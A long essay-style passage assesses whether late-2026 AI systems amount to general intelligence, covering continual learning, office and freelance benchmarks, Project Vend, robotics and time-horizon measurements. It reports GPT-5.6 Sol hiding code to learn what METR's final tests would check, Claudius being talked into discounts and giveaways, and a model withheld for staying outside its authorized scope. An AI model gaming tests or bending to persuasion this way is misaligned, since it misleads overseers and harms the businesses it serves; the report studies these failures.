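In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment with harnesses that models wrote for themselves, the models' revisions helped less on new games than on the games they had learned from. One would expect this if the models mostly recorded solutions instead of acquiring a general skill, but two revisions are too few to establish that they did.

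However, Astra succeeded on ARC-AGI-3 with fixed weights and retained reasoning, which suggests that learning within a context window can accomplish a lot, at least when the rules stay the same.

AI companies' spending may be another clue. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed to the many firms that build practice environments in which AI models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argued that this approach would be doomed if companies were close to a model that learns like a person, since such a model could pick up these skills at work. That doesn't quite follow, because a company that wants to sell a product this year has good reason to pay for skills that a better learner might acquire by itself next year.

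### How Patel changed his mind

By November 2026 Patel had changed his forecast, though his diagnosis was the same. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. His main reason is the progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward. Patel thinks AI research also contains many well-defined problems with checkable answers, so he expects AI to speed up its own development soon.

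This forecast doesn't assume that anyone has solved continual learning. Eleven days later, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, repeated that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He called GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He expects automated research to close such gaps and produce systems as general as people within a year of GPT-7 or GPT-8. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had made much the same argument when commenting under Patel's 2025 essay. He gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel did at the time, because he expected AI to speed up the research.

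One of Patel's newer examples is already doubtful. He says that people master unfamiliar video games much faster than AI does, but Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3. The video editor is a better example, because an editor needs months to learn what one client and one audience like, and those tastes keep changing.

Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, doesn't expect current progress to lead to superintelligence. He thinks models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train large models, which will make experiments much easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature".

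Patel still thinks that AGI has not arrived and that something basic is missing, but he now has the more dramatic forecast. These views are compatible because how serious a gap is doesn't determine how soon someone will close it.

### People who cannot form new memories

People with severe amnesia are the obvious counterexample to the claim that general intelligence requires lasting memory. The best known is Henry Molaison. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon removed parts of both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterward he could hardly form new memories of events. Yet his IQ was 112, above average, when the psychologist Brenda Milner tested him in 1955.

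Molaison would probably have lost nearly all the points for memory storage on the AGI score. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they compare AI with a well-educated adult whose memory works, and that they never called people with amnesia unintelligent. That reply is consistent, but it means a zero for storage shows only that a system lacks an ability most people have, not that it lacks general intelligence.

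Molaison had spent 27 years learning before his operation, but this doesn't distinguish him from a language model, which also learns an enormous amount before its weights are fixed. More relevantly, he depended on other people's care for the rest of his life. Definitions of AGI such as OpenAI's require a system to do most jobs with little supervision, which Molaison couldn't do despite his intelligence. His case therefore supports the claim that today's models are intelligent much more than the claim that they can replace workers.

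Notes are a less reliable substitute for memory when there is nothing to check them against. *Why We Need Continual Learning* (Aubakirova and Bornstein, 2026), an essay for a venture capital firm, compares language models to the main character of *Memento*, who has amnesia and relies on Polaroids and tattooed notes. Because he can't check his notes against his memory, other people can manipulate him, and he eventually leaves himself a misleading clue on purpose. A bookkeeping agent is better off because it can compare its notes with the bank account, but many of the things it needs to remember leave no such record.

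Molaison also kept the ability to learn skills through practice, which an agent with notes may lack. Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. Over three days he made fewer and fewer mistakes, even though he didn't remember having practised. An agent with fixed weights and a complete set of notes can describe every earlier attempt, but it gets better only if reading the notes helps. The notes probably wouldn't help much on a task like mirror drawing or playing the saxophone.

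## How well do AI agents work with software, businesses and robots?

Supporters of the integration argument count connections to software and machines among the missing pieces. Even an agent with a perfect memory can't collect a debt if it can't send the reminder. Engineers are adding these connections quickly. Agents can now operate most programs that a person can, but they still fail to finish a large share of professional work, and they have achieved much less with physical machines.

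### From text to action

An agent like the bookkeeper's usually needs a connector to look up an invoice with a tool call. A connector is software that translates tool calls into requests to one particular program's API, its interface for other software. Connectors are fast and exact, but a developer has to write one for every program and update it when the program changes. Some programs, especially old ones that a company built for itself, have no API.

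An agent that controls the screen and keyboard directly can use the buttons and menus already in programs made for people, so a single screen-control tool can replace a separate connector for each program. The harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an instruction, such as a position to click or the number 4471 to type. The harness carries this out and takes another screenshot, repeating until the job is done. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, calls screen control the main practical change that GPT-6 Astra brings for companies. OpenAI tells customers they can start "without extensive preparation or engineering work".

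Screen control is slower than a connector and gives the agent more power. An agent controlling the screen can do whatever the logged-in user can, such as delete an invoice that a search-only connector could only find, so it needs better judgement about what to leave alone. OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in internal tests of whether it stayed within its scope and authorization, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026).

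A language model can control a robot in much the same way, by sending it commands or writing a program for it to run. Other software usually handles balance and the movement of each joint, because these need correcting many times a second and a large language model is too slow for that.

### Tests of computer use and office work

OpenAI published three scores relevant to this kind of work when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Newer models have since beaten all three.

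| Test | What the agent has to do | GPT-6 Astra | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | long tasks on a desktop computer | 72.6% | Claude Fable 5.2: 89.3% on version 2.1 |
| AutomationBench | workflows across several business applications | 41.4% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 53.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | multistep professional projects | 59.3% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 5.2 points higher |

These percentages don't all mean the same thing. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long workflows, and OpenAI's 72.6% includes partial credit and covers only the workflows that work without the internet. An agent that finds the right figures and enters them in a spreadsheet, but then sends the file to the wrong person, may still get many of the points, even though its employer would probably call the job a failure.

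Claude Opus 5's scores show how much partial credit matters. OpenAI lists it at 70.2% with partial credit, only slightly behind Astra. Snorkel AI, which ranks models by fully completed workflows, lists Opus 5 at 44.33%. The two figures may not cover exactly the same tasks, but they suggest that an agent scoring around 70% with partial credit finishes fewer than half of its jobs.

Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by about ten points, rather than seventeen, when both are scored on version 2.1 of the test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Astra at 79.5% on that version, about seven points above Astra's score on version 2.0.

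The main difficulty for AI agents using software is now completing a long series of steps without skipping one or misreading what the job requires. They have less trouble finding the right button. Astra scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate a given item on a crowded professional screen, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AutomationBench tests how well agents do business tasks when they don't have to control a screen. Zapier, which connects business applications, built the test from the kinds of workflow its customers use. Agents reach the applications through APIs, have to follow the company's rules, and encounter irrelevant or misleading records. They are graded only on whether the right data ended up in the right systems, so an agent fails if, for example, it updates the wrong customer's record because two customers have similar names. Even with all the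 access they need, the best models fail nearly half of these tasks.

Small differences between scores on this test don't mean much, because the reported score for the same model varies by source. OpenAI reports 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while a Zapier post republished by eChai Ventures reports 28.8%.

Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers longer professional projects with results that a grader can verify. Here, too, Astra's score of 59.3% is much higher than the share of tasks it completes, which Snorkel AI puts at 34.2%. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports results on a revised version with 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries. Astra passed 42.6% of them and the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9%, a difference of four tasks. The leading entries also ran in different harnesses, so the ranking doesn't show which model is best.

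GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scores about 64.5% if OpenAI used the same version of the test as in September. The lower price may matter more to employers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that the new model reached the higher score for less than a third of the cost. Basis, an accounting start-up that tried the model early, told OpenAI that its long accounting jobs took half as long on average.

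### Work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index sets a stricter standard. It consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and web design. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects total over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. Scale AI reports that the typical project took a person about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and people compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

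| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent when the test came out | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which covers models up to Fable 5, describes several failures. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5 made a much better ring than earlier AI models, but the small prongs that hold the stone were crude and rounded, and a jeweller wouldn't have accepted it. Another client needed a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it came from an image generator, and the actual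 3D model was a misshapen block without textures.

The bad ring shows an ordinary lack of skill. The bathroom error is worse because the client wouldn't notice it until they opened the 3D file, and they might have ordered tiles by then.

The fake also helps to explain why people still have to grade the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to agree with human graders on older models. On newer models it passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, while human graders passed 6.25%. Judging a 3D design properly means opening it in the right program and inspecting it, which requires much the same skill as making it.

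A lack of integration does not explain why Fable 5 failed 84% of the projects. The agents worked on a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, controlled the screen directly, and had up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics chip when they needed one.

Adding a critic did help. Agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work, so the Center for AI Safety had a second agent criticise each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. This partly supports the integration argument, because results improved without any change to the weights, but the models still weren't close to a professional standard. The largest jump in the table, from 17.9% to 41.3%, came with a new model. Anthropic may also have improved its harness, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large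 gain, because the earlier agents were already well equipped.

Results depend heavily on which projects are tested. GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. On GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, experts rated the same model's work as good as a professional's or better in 70.9% of cases. DevStyler reports that figure and 83.0% for GPT-5.4. Someone who looked only at GDPval might have concluded that AI had nearly met OpenAI's economic definition of AGI, which the Remote Labor Index score would not support. GDPval mostly involves documents, spreadsheets and slides, which suit a language model, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects include many 3D designs, videos and sound recordings. Neither is a fair sample of all the work that people pay for. OpenAI defines AGI by economic value, but one of its economic-work tests was missing from the Astra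 launch, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted.

On programming tasks, AI tends to do worse the longer a job would take a person, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern on the Remote Labor Index. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art that would have taken a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. This is a reason to doubt that anyone can use a single time horizon to predict when AI will be able to do most jobs.

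### A shop with an AI manager

Even in the freelance projects, somebody has already decided what needs doing and written it down. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a third test, and concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can take over whole professions. Such tests leave out work like running a business, where nobody writes the manager a brief, the problems overlap, and some customers want things for free.

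Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, began with a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gave models $500 and a vending machine to run for months of simulated time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. How much the simulated customers bought depended on the price, the weather and the day of the week, but they never haggled. Some runs still failed. In its worst run, Sonnet ended with less money than it started with, and several models never recovered after misunderstanding when a delivery would arrive.

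In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs then had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a real shop, a small self-service one in Anthropic's San Francisco office, for about a month in spring 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, searched the web for suppliers, kept notes and talked to customers over the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves when it asked them to. The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

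Its mistakes were of several kinds:

- **Missed opportunities.** A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sell online for about $15. Claudius said it would keep the request in mind.
- **Prices below cost.** After one employee asked for a cube of tungsten, Claudius stocked up on metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. This caused its largest loss.
- **Invented facts.** For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.
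- **Giving in.** Employees talked it into discount codes and free items. When one of them asked whether a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made sense, given that nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff, it agreed that this was a problem and announced that it would end the discounts. Within days it was offering them again.

Anthropic blamed many of these mistakes on missing scaffolding, such as better business tools and more careful instructions. It tested this version of the integration argument in the project's second phase, later in 2025. Anthropic gave Claudius a customer-tracking system, better web search, and an inventory list that showed what each item had cost. It also required Claudius to look up both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. The shop mostly stopped having loss-making weeks, and this requirement was one of the changes that helped most.

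Some of the mistakes were clearly due to missing tools. For example, an agent that can't see what it paid for a cube will have trouble pricing it, and a list of costs solves that. But Anthropic also replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the tools.

Claudius's tendency to give in to customers was harder to fix. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to keep Claudius disciplined, and discounts fell by about 80%. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds and store credits rose instead. It was built on the same kind of model as Claudius and had the same weakness. Anthropic thought training was the cause, since a model trained to be helpful tends to treat customers as a friend would rather than as a shopkeeper would.

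The agents also did not know what a business may legally do, or failed to use that knowledge. When an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were enthusiastic until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Sonnet 4.5 could almost certainly have explained both laws if asked, but it did not notice that it needed to consider them while running the shop.

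Reporters at The Wall Street Journal, who had a version of the shop in their newsroom, pushed the agent harder than Anthropic's staff had. They persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 it had bought for "marketing purposes", and the business ended more than $1,000 in debt. The simulated customers in *Vending-Bench* would not have tried to talk the agent into giving away its stock.

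A model from late 2026 would very probably do better. Current models are much stronger than Sonnet 4.5, and in OpenAI's tests on computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, Astra produced unintended harmful outcomes in 2.4% of tasks, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But these gains came from training. The lesson of Project Vend for the bookkeeper is that good records will stop an agent from sending a reminder for the wrong amount, but won't stop a persuasive debtor from talking it into cancelling the invoice. Companies can require human approval for such decisions, as many do with junior employees, but an agent that needs approval for every unusual request is less autonomous than OpenAI's definition of AGI requires.

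### Does AGI have to act in the physical world?

In July 2026 Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, claimed that AI had already passed the common-sense meaning of AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who also teaches there, replied by pointing to robots and cars.

For years, LeCun has pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice and that a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table without special training. He argues that a system that can pass a bar exam but can't do either lacks a basic understanding of how the world works, and that more text won't supply it. He has a stake in this because he founded a company that develops an alternative to language models, but that doesn't weaken the examples.

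Wilson's claim is easy to defend for anything that people do at a computer. A person from 2010 who spent a week with Astra would probably call it a general intelligence. They might change their mind after learning that it couldn't make coffee. Common sense isn't enough to decide which reaction should count.

Some older tests for AGI required a body. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, compares Astra with a long list of proposals, including two such tests. In Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar home and work out how to make coffee. In the robot student test, it has to enrol at a university, attend classes as people do and earn a degree. Melanie Mitchell explained that common definitions later dropped physical tasks, partly because robots kept failing at them. This gives LeCun some support, because difficulty is a poor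 reason to decide that an ability was never part of general intelligence.

The example of cars has become less convincing. Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and in a 2025 comparison covering 56.7 million miles, the company's researchers found that they had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads. AI can therefore drive, but Waymo built a specialised system over many years, and LeCun's complaint was that machines don't learn to drive as quickly as teenagers do. Waymo's success also doesn't count towards Astra's generality, because abilities spread across several AI systems don't necessarily belong to any one of them. The AGI Society makes the same point about a mathematical proof that came from a stronger internal OpenAI model.

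### What language models can do with robots

Two experiments at Anthropic provide the most direct evidence of how well general models work with machines. In *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees who weren't robotics experts split into two teams and programmed four-legged robots to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both teams completed. Claude couldn't do the work alone at the time because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

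Ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working by itself. A researcher plugged in a laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands.

| | Time for the four tasks that both human teams completed |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | under 10 minutes |

These tasks were mostly programming, such as connecting to the camera and laser sensor or writing software to steer the robot. Claude still failed to fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball in roughly the right direction, but didn't control it well enough to bring it back. People using a hand-held controller managed this after some practice by watching where the ball went and adjusting each push.

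The comparison isn't quite fair to Claude, because the human volunteers also failed when they tried to write a program that would fetch the ball without anyone steering. A researcher with more robotics experience then succeeded, so the robot was physically capable of it. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could probably succeed too, with more time and scaffolding.

Newer models are improving at such tasks, at least in simulation. On RoboDojo Sim, a set of simulated robot tasks, Anthropic reports 64.9% for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. Real kitchens are harder than simulated ones, because a cup can be wet, cracked or hidden behind something, and a robot that drops it can't start again. A score of 65% would also be unacceptable in a home, where people wouldn't keep a robot that broke every third cup.

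Those who think AGI needs no body can reasonably argue that remote control is enough. A crane operator moves heavy loads by working the controls, and a surgeon can operate through a machine from another room. If an AI can control cranes, cars, laboratory equipment and rented robots through their software, it doesn't need a body of its own, and on their view acting in the physical world is another integration problem. It can also pay people to do what machines can't, as Claudius did when it asked Andon Labs to restock the shelves.

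An AI that can control a robot remotely doesn't need a body of its own, but it still needs the skill to operate the robot. The crane operator is useful because they can judge how a load will swing. In Project Fetch, the people and Claude both had a working connection to the same robot, but the people succeeded because they could correct a push while the ball was still rolling. A fair test of the remote-control argument would have a person and an AI operate identical machines in a place unfamiliar to both, and compare how much of the work each got done. Project Fetch is a small version of that test, and in June 2026 the AI was far better at setting up the robot but worse at playing with the ball.

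## Can AI agents notice and correct their own mistakes?

The people who fetched the beach ball in Project Fetch saw each push go wrong and adjusted the next one. An agent doing office work needs the same ability, because a long job gives it many chances to make mistakes. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any error ruins the job, a 100-step job succeeds about 37% of the time. If the agent catches and repairs four in five errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the job succeeds about 82% of the time.

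For an agent that makes an error on a share e of its steps and repairs a share c of those errors, the chance of finishing n steps without a lasting error is:

chance of success = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

| Share of errors repaired (e = 1%) | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| none | 37% | 1% |
| 50% | 61% | 8% |
| 80% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | 95% | 78% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

Repairing 80% of its errors lets the agent do a job five times as long with the same chance of success. But checking can do harm if the agent "corrects" steps that were right. When errors are rare, even a low rate of these false corrections can outweigh the repairs. Suppose the agent still repairs 80% of its errors but spoils 1% of its correct steps. The success rate per step then falls from 99% to 98.8%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps falls to about 30%, which is worse than without checking.

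The formula assumes that errors are independent and that every lasting error is fatal. A misspelt reminder rarely matters, so the formula can be too pessimistic. It can also be too optimistic, because one wrong payment date may cause several more errors.

### What time horizons measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than with single steps. In the accompanying paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring how well agents handle longer tasks by their 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

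METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. An agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The same curve crosses 80% at h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is the 80% horizon. Both horizons are measured in human time, not in how long an agent can work alone, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

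If an agent failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, its chance of success would halve with every additional h minutes, where h is its 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Its 80% horizon would be log₂(1.25) × h, or about 0.32h. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours should then have an 80% horizon of nearly four hours.

Huxiu's article *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), published a week after GPT-6 Astra's launch, gives Astra a time horizon of 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes at 80%. These figures closely resemble METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a much older model.

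| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | any | | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 (METR, August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, March 2026) | 11 h 59 min | just over 1 h | about 0.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Huxiu) | 12 h | 70 min | 0.10 |

The GPT-5 figures are METR's, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*. Huxiu may have attached Opus 4.6's numbers to Astra. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new results that METR published on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR found that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal doesn't give the success rate, but if it is METR's usual 50%, the 12-hour figure is far too low for Astra.

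### Why the 80% horizon is so short

The low ratio for Opus 4.6 comes partly from METR's curve. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) found that a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. That change alone raises the ratio from about 0.1 to more than 0.2. Errors in the estimated task lengths probably also lower the 80% horizon and raise the 50% one.

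The rest may come from differences between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. An agent with a constant failure rate would have mixed results on nearly all of them. GPT-5 seems to have lacked something that certain tasks required and that more care on each step would not have supplied.

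A low ratio therefore doesn't show that an agent is bad at correcting itself. An agent with a 1% error rate per step has an even chance of finishing 69 steps and an 80% chance of finishing 22. If it repairs four errors in five, these become 346 and 111 steps, but the ratio stays at 0.32. Self-correction lengthens both horizons, so their lengths are better evidence of it than the ratio, though an agent that makes fewer errors in the first place would also have longer horizons.

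If the low ratio is real, an employer who needs 80% reliability can delegate only much shorter jobs than the headline figure suggests. Many employers need more than 80%. In a January note on common misreadings of time horizons, METR (2026) said that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that nobody can measure a 99% horizon without a much larger set of tasks. Measuring it would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, and if even 2% of them were broken, every model's 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

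The horizons are uncertain too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The long tasks that matter most for such a model are also the least well measured, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although their doubling time hardly changed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

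Real work may be harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's results with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The extrapolation gave September's best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The companies' data gave about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. The gap is too large to dismiss, but part of it may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible at every length, even a perfect agent would fail too often to have an 80% horizon.

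### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

A different way to study reliability is to ask a model easy questions repeatedly. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and the versions within a family differ only in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times without tools.

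The main score is the probability that a model answers all four versions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. This standard is strict. A model that always answers three versions correctly but gets the fourth wrong once in six attempts scores only one third for that family, because four attempts drawn at random from those six would include the wrong answer two-thirds of the time.

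| Model | One try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter score. They would have done much worse if their errors had been scattered at random. GPT-6.2 Astra, which was right 97.8% of the time, would then have given 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time, but it did so 92.4% of the time. Its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Giving it four tries instead of one raised the share of questions it could solve by only 0.1 percentage points, so running it again and comparing the answers would catch very few of its mistakes.

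While writing the test, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so these error rates are higher than a user would see on ordinary easy questions. They also removed questions that fewer than three of four human testers had solved, which favours people. Even so, the testers got 90.8% of the remaining questions right. They answered one version from each family, once, with pen and paper, so nobody knows how they would have done on the 16-answer standard. If their errors were independent, they would have met that standard about 21% of the time.

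People and models make different kinds of mistakes. Across all the questions that Kelly and colleagues considered, people did worst at mathematical and rule-following tasks and best at visual ones. When listing the capital letters in one sentence, three of the four testers left out a letter or added one. The models did best at mathematical and rule-following tasks and worst at visual ones, and visual errors made up 73% of their wrong answers.

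People make mistakes on simple tasks too often for accuracy alone to explain how they finish long jobs. METR's March analysis mentions research that puts human failure rates on trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. At those rates, a person who never corrected a mistake would have a 37% to 61% chance of completing 100 steps without error. Competent bookkeepers do better mostly because they notice that a total looks wrong, or because a colleague or customer points out the mistake.

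### Feedback and reflection

An agent can learn of an error from outside feedback, such as a failed test or a bounced e-mail. It can also find an error just by reviewing its own work. In early studies of self-correction, researchers sometimes confused these two abilities.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and then improve it. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision and to 89.0% after two, because it spoiled more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones. Some previous studies had reported gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3%. An agent at work has no answer key, so those gains are weak evidence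 that it could find its own errors.

Models can also be worse at noticing an error when it is their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The 14 models, none of them trained to reason at length, often corrected the user but continued from the same error when it appeared to be theirs. On average, this blind spot prevented 64.5% of the corrections they could otherwise make. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the problem. The weights stayed fixed, so the models could already correct the error but didn't start to, which favours the integration argument. Tsui's explanation is that the human-written examples models train on rarely show someone making a mistake and then fixing it.

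Uncorrected errors can lead to more errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the simple task of looking up numbers and keeping a running total, and planted wrong totals in the record of earlier steps. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger models had the same problem. Models that reasoned before each step largely avoided it. A harness might help other models by removing failed attempts from the context window, but only if something has identified them as failures.

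Training can improve self-correction directly. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) rewarded a Gemini model for improving its answer on a second attempt. Before training, the second attempt lowered the model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 52.6% to 41.4%, while after training it raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. For agents, *Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) created training examples by cutting off the model's own failed attempts at the first error the model could recognise and attaching a successful continuation. Across three simulated environments, the model did about 5.6% better than with other training methods.

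The negative result from 2023 is therefore out of date for many problems that a model can work through in text. In *Humanity's First Exam*, more reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's 16-answer score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%. Kelly and colleagues attribute such gains to models catching procedural mistakes. Thinking longer doesn't help much if a model has misread the picture. On visual tasks, the same extra reasoning raised the score only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

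### What tests and second checkers can add

A test works best when there is a clear external signal to check against. The bookkeeper's harness can compare every recorded payment with the bank statement and block a reminder if they don't match. The model doesn't have to notice the mismatch, but it still has to find out which record is wrong and correct it without damaging others. Programming agents probably owe much of their success to signals like this, because broken software tends to produce error messages.

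A capable agent may also pass a test without doing the task. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its standard harness. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the final tests would check. Sol's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs with cheating. An agent that tries to get around a failed test, instead of using it to find mistakes in its work, gets little benefit from the feedback.

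For work without a clear test, a developer can add a second model as a checker. Suppose each of two checkers catches 80% of errors. If they miss different errors, together they let through only 4%, and the 100-step job succeeds 96% of the time. If they miss the same errors, the second checker adds nothing and the success rate stays at 82%. *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that models share many blind spots, even when different companies built them. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while nearly all of them answered the other three correctly. The Center for AI Safety improved its freelance agents' work by adding a critic, but if the agent and the critic both misjudge a bathroom design, the critic can easily approve it.

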